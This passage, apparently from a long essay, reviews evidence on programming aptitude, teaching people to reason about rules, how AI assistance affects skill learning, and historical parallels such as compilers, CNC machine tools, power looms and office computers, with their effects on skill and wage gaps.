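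Third Bit's *We Got Boinged!* (2008), a post by one of four researchers who repeated the study, reports that they could not reproduce its result. Bornat later withdrew the paper, which no journal had published. In his notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *The camel doesn’t have two humps*, he writes that "Dehnadi didn't discover a programming aptitude test" and that the two of them had not shown that nature trumps nurture. Bornat still thinks Dehnadi found something worth studying, but says he would rather understand how people learn than look for aptitude.

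The two humps may not exist either. Elizabeth Patitsas and three co-authors examined 778 sets of final grades in computer science courses at the University of British Columbia from 1996 to 2013. Only 45 sets, or 5.8%, passed a statistical test for more than one hump, and chance alone could have produced up to about 16 of those. The camel paper still has influence because it rings true to many, according to an introduction to their paper in Communications of the ACM. The researchers also showed 53 computer science professors ambiguous charts of data that a computer had drawn at random from a single bell curve. Professors were more likely to see two humps if the researchers had reminded them of the common belief that grades split this way, or if they thought some students are born better at computing.

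Basnet, Payne and colleagues, in *Exploring Bimodality in Introductory Computer Science Performance Distributions*, also found no double hump in three introductory courses at a university in the United States. But weak students may drop out before they get a grade. The University of Waterloo's CTE blog describes four course offerings whose grades all had two humps when students who withdrew counted as failing. Only one offering did when those students were left out.

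Marks that form a single hump can still come from two groups of students. Two equally large groups with the same spread merge into one hump unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. If one group averaged 60 and the other 75, with a standard deviation of 10 in each, a chart of all the marks would show one hump. But a test that split students at the midpoint of 67.5 would misplace about 23% of each group. So even if two groups exist, the grades rule out the clean division that the camel paper described, and differences in programming ability look like a matter of degree.

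### Teaching people to reason about rules

Differences of degree can still be permanent if teaching doesn't change them. Much of the research on whether it does uses a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to see whether the rule holds.

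The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 can't break it, because the rule doesn't say that consonants need odd numbers. Few people choose correctly, yet people have no trouble with a rule that a receipt for more than $20 must have a signature on the back. By the same logic, they check the large receipts and the unsigned ones.

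*Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas* (Cheng and Holyoak, 1985) explains the difference by proposing that people reason with general patterns tied to a purpose, such as giving permission, rather than with abstract logical rules. One experiment used the rule that anyone who wants to take action A must first satisfy condition P. Although the rule mentioned nothing familiar, about 60% of people solved the problem, compared with 20% for the original cards.

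These patterns also seem easier to teach. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett's *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* summarises a 1986 study in which neither an intensive session on "if" rules nor a whole course in logic improved performance on such puzzles. Brief instruction about obligations did, especially on puzzles that people could read as obligations. People who learn the pattern check whether everyone under the obligation met it, and whether anyone who didn't meet it was under the obligation. According to a grant summary on Grantome, training in such patterns still helped a week or two later.

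This is encouraging for ordinary business software, whose rules are mostly permissions and obligations. A tester making sure that only orders above £100 get a discount has to check the discounted orders and the small ones, just as with the receipts. It is less encouraging for Lamport's kind of problem, where two programs can interleave in thousands of ways and no everyday pattern covers them.

Some evidence favours logic courses. *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching* (Stenning, 1995) compared undergraduates who learned logic with graphical software and others who learned it in the traditional way. The courses improved their performance on a range of verbal reasoning problems, and the better method depended on the student's aptitudes. The two findings may differ because the researchers tested different problems. The Scientific American opinion piece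 *Kids Should Be Taught to Think Logically* recommends symbolic logic for every American high school, but it reports no trial and asks for more research on what such courses achieve.

Longer training may improve formal reasoning even without logic lessons. Lehman and colleagues tested graduate students at the University of Michigan when they started and again two years later. The 77 law, 87 medical and 24 psychology students had improved at problems with "if" and "if and only if", but the 18 chemistry students had not. The researchers attribute the gains to lawyers working with contracts and permissions, and to doctors and psychologists learning to ask whether a cause is necessary or sufficient.

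The students chose their own subjects, so people who were ready to improve may have chosen law or medicine. Practice on the test probably doesn't explain the improvement, because other students who took it twice in six weeks did no better the second time. Each version had only four problems of this kind. The difference between the subjects was also not statistically significant, so the data are stronger evidence that students in three subjects improved than that chemistry training lacks something the others provide.

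Attridge and Inglis, whose tests of English school pupils were mentioned earlier, followed pupils who had chosen mathematics and others who had chosen English literature. The mathematics pupils' reasoning changed more, although nobody taught them the logic of "if". They moved towards a reading in which "if p then q" tells you nothing when p is false. A tester who reads "if there is an error, a message appears" this way will avoid assuming that no error means no message. The reading gives less help in seeing that no message should mean no error.

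Learning to program may have wider benefits too. In *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (2019), Ronny Scherer and colleagues pooled 105 studies and found that students who learned to program did about half a standard deviation better on tests of other skills. At that difference, the average student who learned to program would outscore about 69% of students in the comparison groups. The benefit was smaller for reasoning than for mathematics. It was also smaller when the comparison group had been learning something else instead of nothing, so some of it probably comes from extra teaching of any kind.

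Together, these studies are strong evidence that people can improve their reasoning. But the gains are modest and often limited to particular kinds of rule, and none of the researchers tested whether their students later wrote better specifications.

### Learning with AI at hand

People learn these skills by practising them, and an AI assistant can do the work they would have practised on. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 developers, most of them junior. All had used Python regularly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

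In a study by Anthropic, developers who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, and those who did not averaged 67%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. The scores differed most on debugging questions, which involve checking code. According to Anthropic, the developers without AI made more mistakes and probably learned from fixing them. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had little to gain from this result.

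The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did with the assistant.

| What participants did with the AI | People | Minutes taken | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
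| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as developers without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. People chose their own way of using the AI, and better developers may have been more curious, so we can't conclude from these averages that asking for explanations protects learning completely.

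Suppose the group without AI was also split evenly between people who would have asked it for explanations and people who would have delegated the work to it. If both kinds would have scored 67% by hand, AI left the askers' scores unchanged and lowered the delegators' by 34 points. But if the askers would have scored 80% by hand and the delegators 54%, which also averages 67%, AI lowered the askers' scores by 13 points and the delegators' by 21. The trial can't distinguish these cases, because it shows only that access to AI lowered the average score.

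The quiz also came minutes after the task, so the loss might later fade or grow. Learning a library is only partly a matter of reasoning, though Trio does require some because a developer has to think about the order in which several tasks might run.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used a purer test of reasoning. They gave 124 American graduates puzzles in which six objects had to go in the one order that satisfied five conditions. Participants first worked alone. For the next 20 minutes, two of three randomly assigned groups could request hints from a simulated AI, each revealing the correct place of one object. Solving a puzzle earned one point, and each hint took away a tenth of a point in one group and almost a fifth in the other. Everyone then worked alone again.

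In this last stage the groups were equally accurate, but access to cheap hints had made people slower. Those who had been able to buy cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those with expensive hints and 92 for those without hints.

Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent more of their time thinking before asking for a hint, while the number of hints they bought made no difference. This matches the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's developers, but in both studies people chose how to behave, and the link Wu and colleagues estimated was barely distinguishable from zero. The puzzles also contained visual marks that suggested the right positions, so some of the improvement may come from spotting the marks rather than from better reasoning.

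A larger effect appeared in schools. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave high-school mathematics students a standard ChatGPT interface. The students' practice grades rose by 48%, but their grades in exams without AI fell by 17%. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought the students were learning faster.

### Ten thousand competitive programmers

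Experiments that last an hour can't show the effect of years of practice with AI. Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website of programming problems and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users have a chess-style rating that rises when they beat others. Anyone can join, and nobody can check whether they use AI. About a quarter of these users had reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils. Contestants in both must get through qualifying rounds, and the finals are supervised and don't allow AI.

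Yao couldn't see who used AI, and instead combined three expected signs of submitting AI-written code into one score: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a failure.

Among users who had not reached either contest's finals, those with a score one standard deviation higher gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, a shortfall of around 6% of the average gain of about 300. Among users who had reached the finals, the link was weaker and could have been zero. Among 67 ICPC finalists who began competing after GitHub Copilot appeared, those whose practice had moved further towards the AI style were in teams that solved slightly more problems, about 0.12 more per standard deviation, compared with an average of 4.8 solved.

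Yao's explanation is that two ways of using AI leave the same traces, and that the qualifying rounds remove people who rely on it to do the work. Suppose that of 100 heavy AI users, 60 have AI solve their practice problems and gain 250 points, while 40 use it to study and gain 350. Together they average 290, slightly less than the 300 everyone else gains. If only the 40 qualify, heavy AI use will look helpful among finalists.

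This is plausible, but the evidence is fragile. Practice habits did not change suddenly when ChatGPT appeared, and the AI-style pattern grew most on hard problems, where AI was weakest. Users outside the finals whose practice moved furthest towards the pattern did not improve measurably more slowly, which is hard to explain if AI was holding them back. The result for finalists depends on requiring them to have stayed active on the site. When Yao relaxed that requirement, AI-style practice went with smaller gains for them as well. Finalists also have coaches and teammates, who might keep them improving whatever tools they use. Yao did not assign anyone to a way of practising, so the study links a kind of practice to slower improvement but doesn't show that AI causes it.

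### How a gap could feed itself

The findings suggest how a small gap in reasoning could grow. People who reason less well find more problems hard and hand more of them to AI. They practise less, so they improve more slowly and fall further behind. If employers hire fewer beginners, as American payroll data suggest, the weakest also miss the practice they would have had at work.

Whether the gap grows depends on which problems people hand over to AI. Suppose one new developer can solve 50% of the problems at work without help and another can solve 30%. Each gets ten problems a week, and each problem they work on themselves, solved or not, adds 0.1 points to their percentage. The table shows the percentage each can solve after 26 weeks.

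| What AI does | Stronger developer | Weaker developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Nothing | 76 | 56 | 20 |
| The problems they can't solve | 64.8 | 38.9 | 25.9 |
| The problems they can already solve | 61.5 | 46.1 | 15.4 |

When AI does the problems they can't solve, the weaker developer practises on three problems in the first week and the stronger on five. When AI does the ones they can solve, the weaker developer practises on seven and the stronger on five, and the gap shrinks. In both cases the two developers learn less than they would without AI, because they practise less. (The example assumes that people learn nothing from the AI's answers, which Shen and Tamkin's results suggest is too pessimistic.)

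Evidence about what beginners hand over to AI is mixed. Daniotti and colleagues found that the newest GitHub users relied on AI most. But in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, and their findings were closer to the last row of the table. Most said they avoided AI where they couldn't check the result. One explained, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". Another had let AI write a rule for a financial project without understanding it. The client found a mistake in the rule, and the team had to undo the work.

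Interviews are a poor way to learn about bad habits. Nearly all 13 interviewees said that AI makes people dependent, and nearly all said they hadn't become dependent themselves. Developers in METR's trial were just as sure that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The interviews also leave out people who never got a job.

Bastos and Ribeiro call the difficulty these beginners face a "formative paradox". Employers increasingly want people who can judge code, but people used to acquire that judgment by writing code, which AI now does. According to 12 of the 13 interviews, though, beginners now ask senior colleagues about design, business rules and the project's conventions instead of how to write something. If specifying and checking are the work that will remain, these are better questions, so a beginner with a patient senior colleague might learn that work sooner than before.

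The best evidence that AI can widen a gap in unaided skill comes from law. In an experiment that Yao summarises, Autor and colleagues gave some practising patent lawyers AI for three months. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed seniors who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than other juniors, but more of them scored either well or poorly. AI seems to have sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Autor and colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can learn anything lasting from practising with AI. If that holds for programming, the people who already know the most would learn the most from using AI.

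Experts can lose skill too. Yao cites a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After they started using AI, their detection rate for precancerous growths in procedures done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not an experiment, so something else may have caused the drop.

The part of the loop about jobs is the least certain, because it assumes that junior jobs teach formal reasoning, which no study here measured. The professionals who disagreed about what "if" meant in a requirement had mostly worked in the field for years, so a job may teach less reasoning than people suppose. In that case, a beginner who missed out on a junior job would mainly lose domain expertise, along with pay and contacts.

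### What could break the loop

Designing the AI so that learners still do the thinking can interrupt the loop. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, another version of the tutor gave hints instead of solutions. It also raised practice grades, and students who used it did not do worse in the exam, which they took without AI. Yao reports a similar result from Wambsganß and colleagues, whose students improved more with a system that gave feedback on their work than with fixed support. In the puzzle experiment, deducting almost a fifth of a point for each hint, instead of a tenth, removed the later slowdown.

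Students who used the tutor with hints did no worse on the exam than those who had no AI, but they did no better either. A school can choose which tutor its students use in class, but at home they can open a chatbot that gives answers. Anthropic points out that Claude and ChatGPT both have modes designed for learning. Since using them is optional, they will mostly help people who already want to learn.

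Tests without AI are another option. Yao cites an MIT committee that suggests letting students use AI freely on assignments if the main assessment prohibits it. Employers also have a reason to like such tests, because in experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, also cited by Yao, judges became 4 to 9% less accurate at picking good applicants when the applicants could use ChatGPT.

But a test may only reveal a gap. If people's habits are fixed, those who learned will pass an AI-free test and get the opportunities, which would widen the gap in jobs and pay. The test narrows the gap in skill only if knowing about it makes people practise differently. Yao's data can't show whether it does, because nobody assigned the contests at random. Shen and Tamkin's trial gives a small reason to doubt it. They told everyone at the start that there would be a quiz, and the AI group still learned less. But they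 also asked people to work as fast as possible, and the quiz had no consequences, so a serious exam might have more effect.

Deadlines at work resemble the instruction to hurry. Three of the 13 Brazilian beginners worked in teams whose schedules assumed that they used AI. Eight could use it but had no training in it, and only one had a structured course. One learned to program by hand from a senior colleague who disliked AI. Bastos and Ribeiro did not measure how much any of them learned, so their study describes employers' practices without showing which ones work.

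Employers also have weak reasons to pay for training. A firm that gives a junior developer time to solve problems without AI loses output now, and a competitor can hire that person later. Several Brazilian interviewees thought firms preferred one senior developer with AI to several juniors. The patent lawyers suggest that giving juniors AI on the job is not enough training for most of them.

Brief training might work. The 1986 study gave only brief instruction about obligations, and the rules it covered resemble those in ordinary business software. A firm could teach the same material in an afternoon, then have a randomly chosen half of its new developers write down which cases a rule covers before they ask an AI to implement it. Six months later, the firm could test the developers without AI, on instructions that contain gaps, to see whether the habit had lasted.

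## What earlier technologies did to skill gaps

Nobody has run that trial yet, but machines have taken over parts of skilled jobs several times before. Those cases show who ended up on each side of the skill gap and how long the gap lasted.

### Compilers and the programmers they were meant to replace

The closest earlier example is programming itself. In the 1940s, the mathematicians Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann divided the work between a planner, who analysed the problem, and a coder, who turned the plan into machine instructions. Ensmenger (2010) explains in *Making Programming Masculine* that they saw coding as mechanical work for low-level clerks, most of whom would be women.

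The division between planning and coding soon broke down. Early computers were so slow that a good coder had to place each instruction on a rotating drum so that it passed the reading head at the moment the machine needed it. Both tasks took skill, and in practice one person did them.

Compilers then took over much of the coding. IBM delivered the first compiler for its FORTRAN language in 1957, and the specification for COBOL, a business language that reads a little like English, followed in 1959. Some employers hoped such languages would let them hire cheaper people. A book review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) notes that COBOL might have let managers understand programs for themselves. In 1968, IBM advertised another language, PL/1, with Susie Meyers, a young woman who had never programmed before.

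The number of programmers grew anyway. An IBM recruiter quoted in Ensmenger's *Building Castles in the Air* (Communications of the ACM) estimated that there were 15,000 around the end of 1956. A 1967 study counted 100,000 in the United States, which implies growth of about 21% a year, and found an immediate need for 50,000 more. If compilers had only halved the work in each program, firms must have been ordering more than thirteen times as many programs to employ that many people. The 1956 count is uncertain. Ensmenger also reports that one employer's 700 programmers made up almost three-fifths of the world's total that year, which would put the total at about 1,200 and make the growth even faster. *Fortune* wrote in 1967 that programming was probably the best-paid technical occupation in the country.

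Compilers opened programming to people without a technical background, but these people got in by becoming programmers. Firms were so short of staff that they tested their own secretaries for aptitude, and one New York company tested prisoners at Sing Sing. A 1968 study described a successful team that included a former farmer, a former keypunch operator, a musician and a mathematics graduate, of whom the mathematics graduate was rated the least competent. In the first government figures, from 1970, women made up 22.5% of programmers. By 1968, however, a skill gap had appeared within the occupation, and a professional group was warning of too many poorly trained programmers while firms still competed for good ones.

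Some of the later barriers had little to do with skill. In 1965 the Association for Computing Machinery began requiring a four-year degree for membership, when male undergraduates outnumbered women by almost two to one. Ensmenger argues that such steps, taken to raise the profession's standing, did much to make it male.

Skill at drum timing and similar tricks lost most of its value within about ten years. Working out what the program should do remained valuable, as the claim about formal reasoning would predict, but compilers couldn't help with that. COBOL would have accepted the shopkeeper's discount rule almost word for word and silently applied the generous reading, because it too groups "and" before "or". A current model may respond with a clarifying question. The history of compilers is therefore better evidence about how many programmers will have work when code becomes easier to produce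 than about which programmers will still have work when a tool can help clarify what the program should do.

### Sixty years of testing programmers for logic

Employers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that programming needed a special kind of mind, and they tried to test for it. IBM's Programmer Aptitude Test, developed in 1955, asked people to continue number series, complete analogies between figures and solve arithmetic problems. *Programmer aptitude?*, a page on the history website The Computer Boys, estimates that 80% of businesses used some aptitude test when hiring programmers by 1962, and that half of those used IBM's. *Predictive Validation of a Computer Programmer Selection Test* (Duvall, 1981) cites two surveys from the time with lower figures, in which 96 of 136 firms and 137 of 250 organisations used tests. Only three of those 137 had checked whether a test predicted how well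 people did the job. In 1967, more than 700,000 people took the IBM test, about seven times the number of working programmers.

A few psychologists did check, mostly by comparing scores with supervisors' ratings. *Validation of a Selection Battery for Computer Programmers* (Duvall and Tuseth, 1979) collected the results.

| Programmers | Test | Correlation with supervisors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
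| RAND Corporation, 1952 | Tests thought to suit programming | about 0 |
| 52 at IBM | IBM test | 0.36 |
| 161 at Standard Oil | IBM test | 0.31 |
| 41 on IBM machines | Revised IBM test | 0.44 |
| 13 at Eastman Kodak | IBM test | 0.61 |
| A Midwestern retailer, 1967 | A rival test | 0.31 |
| Four groups, 1971 | The same rival test | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| 32 at a tax-processing company | Later IBM test | not significant |

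Without the tiny Kodak group, the better results are correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45. At that level, a programmer in the top half on the test has a 60 to 65% chance of being in the top half on the ratings. Among the Zurich students who built applications with Claude, reasoning scores correlated with results at 0.35, which is in the same range. The tests, people and outcomes all differed, so the match doesn't prove that AI has left the value of reasoning unchanged. But 0.35 is not evidence of a new divide, because reasoning tests predicted success about that well when people wrote every line themselves.

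The old correlations are probably too low. The tax-processing company considered only applicants who scored at least 51 out of 95, which hides part of the test's value because nobody sees how the lower scorers would have performed. If scores correlate at 0.45 with performance among all applicants and a firm hires only the top half, the correlation among those it hires drops to about 0.29. Supervisors' ratings are also a rough measure of performance, and even *Results of a programmer performance prediction study* (Reinstedt, 1967), which covered 534 programmers at 24 companies, relied on ratings. The tax-processing study had only 32 people, so a correlation had to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, and the study would have missed a typical effect about half the time.

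Other problems have the opposite effect. Copies of the IBM test circulated in college fraternities, and people who retook it usually passed. Tuseth found that a weighted combination of reasoning, clerical and supervisory judgment tests correlated at 0.60 with performance among 38 programmers, but weights chosen to fit 38 people will nearly always fit another 38 less well.

The tests predicted how well people learned programming better than how well they did the job. At one computer manufacturer, scores on the rival test correlated at 0.52 to 0.71 with trainees' grades. Courses, like the tests, set defined problems with right answers, but the job involves more than that. In 1963 two researchers had programmers and their supervisors describe the best programmer they had ever known. Logical thinking was part of one of the six traits that emerged, and the others included cooperation, clear communication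 and thoroughness. IBM also found no significant link between having a mathematics degree and doing well as a programmer.

Ensmenger thinks firms kept using tests they hadn't checked mainly because they could test thousands of people for little more than the price of the paper. The questions also favoured the schooling that men typically had, and people came to picture programmers as men like those who passed. So for decades, employers rewarded the appearance of precise reasoning on weak evidence.

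### Machine tools that ran on programs

Until the 1970s, a machinist read an engineering drawing and turned wheels and levers by hand to cut a metal part. Computer numerical control (CNC) put those movements into a program, so a less skilled person could run the machine while someone else wrote the instructions. CNC is the industrial case most like a coding agent, because it took over the execution and left the specification to people.

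*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) uses the fact that some tools were easier to computerise than others. By value, computer-controlled machines made up 25% of the lathes Japan exported in 1975 and 95% in 1985, when they were still only half of its exported boring, drilling and grinding machines. An industry that already relied in 1958 on tools that were computerised early was therefore more exposed than one that relied on tools computerised later, regardless of its managers' views on automation. The aircraft industry's exposure was about 38% of its tools by 1990, a level car making had not quite reached by 2000.

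The table shows the outcomes associated with an extra 10 percentage points of exposure, roughly the difference between aircraft and cars in 1990. The figures are converted from the economists' logarithmic estimates.

| Group or measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Value produced per worker | +9% |
| Production workers | −11% |
| All workers | −6%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Workers with a high-school education or less | −14% to −21% |
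| College graduates | +19% |
| Union members | no detectable change |
| Workers outside unions | −15% |

The gain for graduates disappears when the analysis excludes the most exposed industry, precision mechanisms. But less educated workers did worse than more educated ones in every version.

Workers who lost ground in metalworking mostly moved to other jobs. Between 1970 and 2000, the share of the population working in metal manufacturing fell by an extra 3.2 points in areas with exposure one standard deviation (3 points) higher. Other factories, and shops for men, took on about as many people, so total employment hardly changed. A smaller number went back to college. Among men without a degree who worked or had last worked in metal manufacturing, about 5% were enrolled in college on average, and 10 points more exposure added 2.5 points. That is a large rise, but more than nine in ten were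 still not retraining this way at any given time. Colleges reacted quickly, and related degrees grew fast from 1970 to 1980.

The effect on the machine operators who stayed is less clear. Boustan and colleagues cite one study that found workshops replacing machinists with unskilled machine tenders, and another that found firms that adopted CNC sought more skill in new operators. Both are possible because a firm can have its operators write the programs or only load the metal.

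Displaced machinists had two advantages that software developers may not have. First, CNC stayed in metalworking for decades because wood and plastic are harder to cut automatically, so machinists could find other factory work. Language models, however, arrived in accounting, law and customer support at about the same time as in programming. Second, 45% of metalworkers belonged to a union in the early 1970s. When General Motors brought CNC into its New Jersey plant in 1984, the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees rather than opposing the machines. A more basic difference is that a CNC machine, unlike a language model, cannot write programs, so the people who programmed it had a role for as long as that stayed true.

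### Power looms and the wait for higher pay

Weaving shows that one machine can raise the pay for a skill and a later one can lower it. When factories began to spin cotton in the 1780s, yarn became cheap, and weavers working at hand looms in their own homes became the bottleneck, so their earnings rose sharply. Those earnings also gave inventors a reason to mechanize weaving, and the power loom then ruined the hand weavers. If cheap code raises the pay of people who specify and check software, AI companies will have the same reason to automate that work.

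The weavers had few alternatives. In 1820 Britain still had twice as many hand-loom weavers as factory workers. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early industrial revolution teach us about technology and work* explains that many refused better-paid factory jobs because conditions were very poor and they would have had little control over their work. Until about 1820 the cotton factories weren't growing fast enough to take many of them, and Lancashire had no other booming industry. Loom repair created far too few jobs. Cotton became one of the largest industries in Britain, yet Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, find that weavers' real wages did not rise for decades. In their account, automation raises pay only if it also creates new tasks in which workers are productive, or if related industries hire enough people.

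At first, most of the people who ran the power looms in the mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, were literate young women from farms, who stayed for a short time. In 1842 the mills gave each weaver more than two looms to watch, and afterwards they increasingly hired local people, including illiterate and Irish workers. *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (Bessen, 2003) finds that literate weavers learned the new technology faster, but that local weavers stayed longer and so repaid the cost of training. The advantage of being able to read declined over time.

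Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, estimates that much of the labour saved in nineteenth-century weaving came from what weavers learned to do, not from inventions. A weaver had to notice a broken thread and restart the loom before the cloth was spoiled, and doing this for several looms at once took practice. Yet in his 2015 book *Learning by Doing*, Bessen argues that weavers' pay rose only decades later, because a skill raises pay only once other employers can recognise and use it. As long as each mill worked in its own way, an experienced weaver had little bargaining power. Developers who have learned to direct AI agents may now be in a similar position, since the tools change every few months and few employers know what to test for.

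Literacy at Lowell is the most hopeful parallel for people who don't reason precisely. It gave some workers an early advantage with a new machine, but the advantage faded as the job became routine and others could learn it by doing. However, literacy only helped weavers learn the job, whereas someone who specifies a program has to reason every time, because the rules differ, as discount rules do from shop to shop.

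Cheaper software, like cheaper cloth, can also lead to more jobs if sales grow enough. In the early decades, mills needed less labour for each yard but hired more weavers, because cheaper cloth sold in much larger quantities. If output per worker doubles, employment rises only if customers buy more than twice as much. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) examines American textiles, steel and cars over two centuries and finds that jobs grew along with productivity for a long time, then fell once customers had most of what they wanted and lower prices no longer brought in many new sales. Nobody knows how close software is to that point.

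### Office computers and the shrinking middle

Office computers changed far more jobs than looms or lathes had. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor and the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers can do tasks for which someone can write down the rules. They called these tasks routine, and examples include adding up invoices and checking that a form is complete. Writing a persuasive letter and cleaning a room are not routine, because no one can write down every step. They found that industries which adopted computers faster cut routine work and added problem-solving and complex communication. Their model accounts for about 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. A secretary's job, for example, could change from typing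 to organising.

Routine work was concentrated in the middle of the pay scale, in offices and on production lines. High-skill and low-skill jobs then grew while those in the middle shrank, a pattern known as skill polarisation. In the United States, sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012, according to Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015).

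Guido Matias Cortes tracked individual Americans in *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* (2016) and found that, among those who left routine jobs, the more able tended to move into professional and managerial work and the less able into manual services such as cleaning and care. Those who stayed had slower pay growth than people who stayed in any other kind of job. This evidence is closer to the claim about formal reasoning than most historical evidence, because it follows people and sorts them by ability. But Cortes inferred ability from earnings, which depend on charm, health and much else as well as reasoning.

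David Card and John DiNardo disputed the idea that computers caused the widening of pay. *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* (2002) points out that American wage inequality rose sharply in the early 1980s, when few people had a computer at work, and then levelled off in the 1990s, while computers went on spreading. They also argued that the theory couldn't explain why the pay gap between men and women narrowed. They thought the falling value of the minimum wage explained much of the early rise. Polarisation answers part of their objection, because if computers hurt middle earners and spared the lowest paid, the gap between those groups could stop growing even as the technology advanced. It doesn't explain why inequality rose so early in the 1980s. Linking a change in developers' pay to AI because both happened after 2022 is open to the same criticism about timing,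 as the dispute over interest rates and over-hiring shows.

Earlier computers executed logic but did not reason. A spreadsheet can apply a discount rule to ten thousand orders in a second, but it can't detect that the rule has two readings. People had to reason about the rules before a machine could follow them, so cheaper computing made their reasoning more valuable. Language models learn from examples and don't need the rules written out, and they can also draw conclusions from rules that people give them. So although for forty years whether a job was routine predicted fairly well whether it was safe from automation, it is a poor guide to what work AI will leave to people.

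### What reasoning has paid since 1980

If computers made reasoning more valuable, people who were good at it should have earned more, and for a while they did. *The Growing Importance of Cognitive Skills in Wage Determination* (Richard Murnane, John Willett and Frank Levy, 1995) compared two groups of Americans who had taken tests of basic mathematics and other skills in their last year of high school. It found that scores had a larger effect on pay at age 24 in 1986 than in 1978, and that they mattered much less two years after leaving school than six years after. Employers seem to need time to find out who reasons well, so studies of young developers in their first jobs may miss a premium that appears later.

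The pay premium for verbal and mathematical skill then fell. In *The Changing Roles of Education and Ability in Wage Determination* (2014), Gonzalo Castex and Evgenia Dechter used two large surveys, begun in 1979 and 1997, that followed young Americans who had taken the armed forces' test of these skills. They found that, among people with the same qualifications, test scores had a 30 to 50% larger effect on pay in the 1980s than in the 2000s. The pay advantage from education grew over the same period.

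Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand offer an explanation in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2016). They date the reversal to about 2000 and compare information technology with a building project, which needs more people during construction than afterwards. Suppose firms want 1,000 computer systems, and each takes 10 people one year to build. If firms build 100 a year, they need 1,000 people for ten years. After that they only replace the 5% that wear out each year, which takes 500 people. Demand for skilled people halves even though firms use more technology than ever. Graduates who can't find the work they trained for then take less skilled jobs and push less educated people out of them.

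The idea is relevant to AI because much of today's demand for people who reason precisely may come from firms rebuilding their software around agents, and that work could run out. However, the theory assumes that firms reach the amount of technology they want, and cheaper software may keep increasing that amount.

In recent decades, the labor market has increasingly valued social skills relative to reasoning alone. David Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) found that between 1980 and 2012, jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by almost 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce. Jobs that required a lot of mathematics but little social contact, including many in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and pay grew most in jobs that required both mathematical and social skills. *The Rising Return to Noncognitive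 Skill* (2022), by Per-Anders Edin and colleagues, used reasoning tests and character interviews of Swedish conscripts and found that the rewards for character traits rose relative to those for cognitive ability between 1992 and 2013.

Deming's explanation is that people with social skills lose less time when they divide work. Suppose two developers each need to deliver one program. One takes 4 hours to specify it and 8 to settle it with the customer, and the other takes 8 and 4. Alone, each spends 12 hours. If the first specifies both programs and the second deals with both customers, each spends 8 hours, plus the time they need to explain things to each other. If explaining takes each of them 1 hour per program, the total is 10 hours each, which is less than working alone. If it takes 3 hours, the total is 14, and they would do better alone. Explaining things badly therefore makes even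 a very precise reasoner less useful to the team.

None of these studies isolates formal reasoning, because some used broad tests of ability and others sorted jobs by the tasks or skills they involve. They show that rewards for such ability can rise for a decade or more and then fall, even when people's ability hasn't changed. The computer age is the best precedent for the claim that machines make clear thinkers more valuable, but that advantage was shrinking about twenty years after it appeared.

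### When schooling catches up

How long a skill gap lasts depends on how fast people acquire the scarce skill. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz make this argument in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). Technology raises demand for educated workers, and schools increase the supply. The graduate premium, the extra pay that college graduates earn over high-school graduates, rises when demand grows faster than supply and falls when supply grows faster.

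With the economists' preferred estimate of how easily firms can swap one kind of worker for the other, the yearly change in the premium is:

(growth in demand − growth in supply) ÷ 1.64

| Period | Growth in supply of graduates, relative to others | Growth in demand | Change in the graduate premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915–40 | 3.19% a year | 2.27% | −0.56% |
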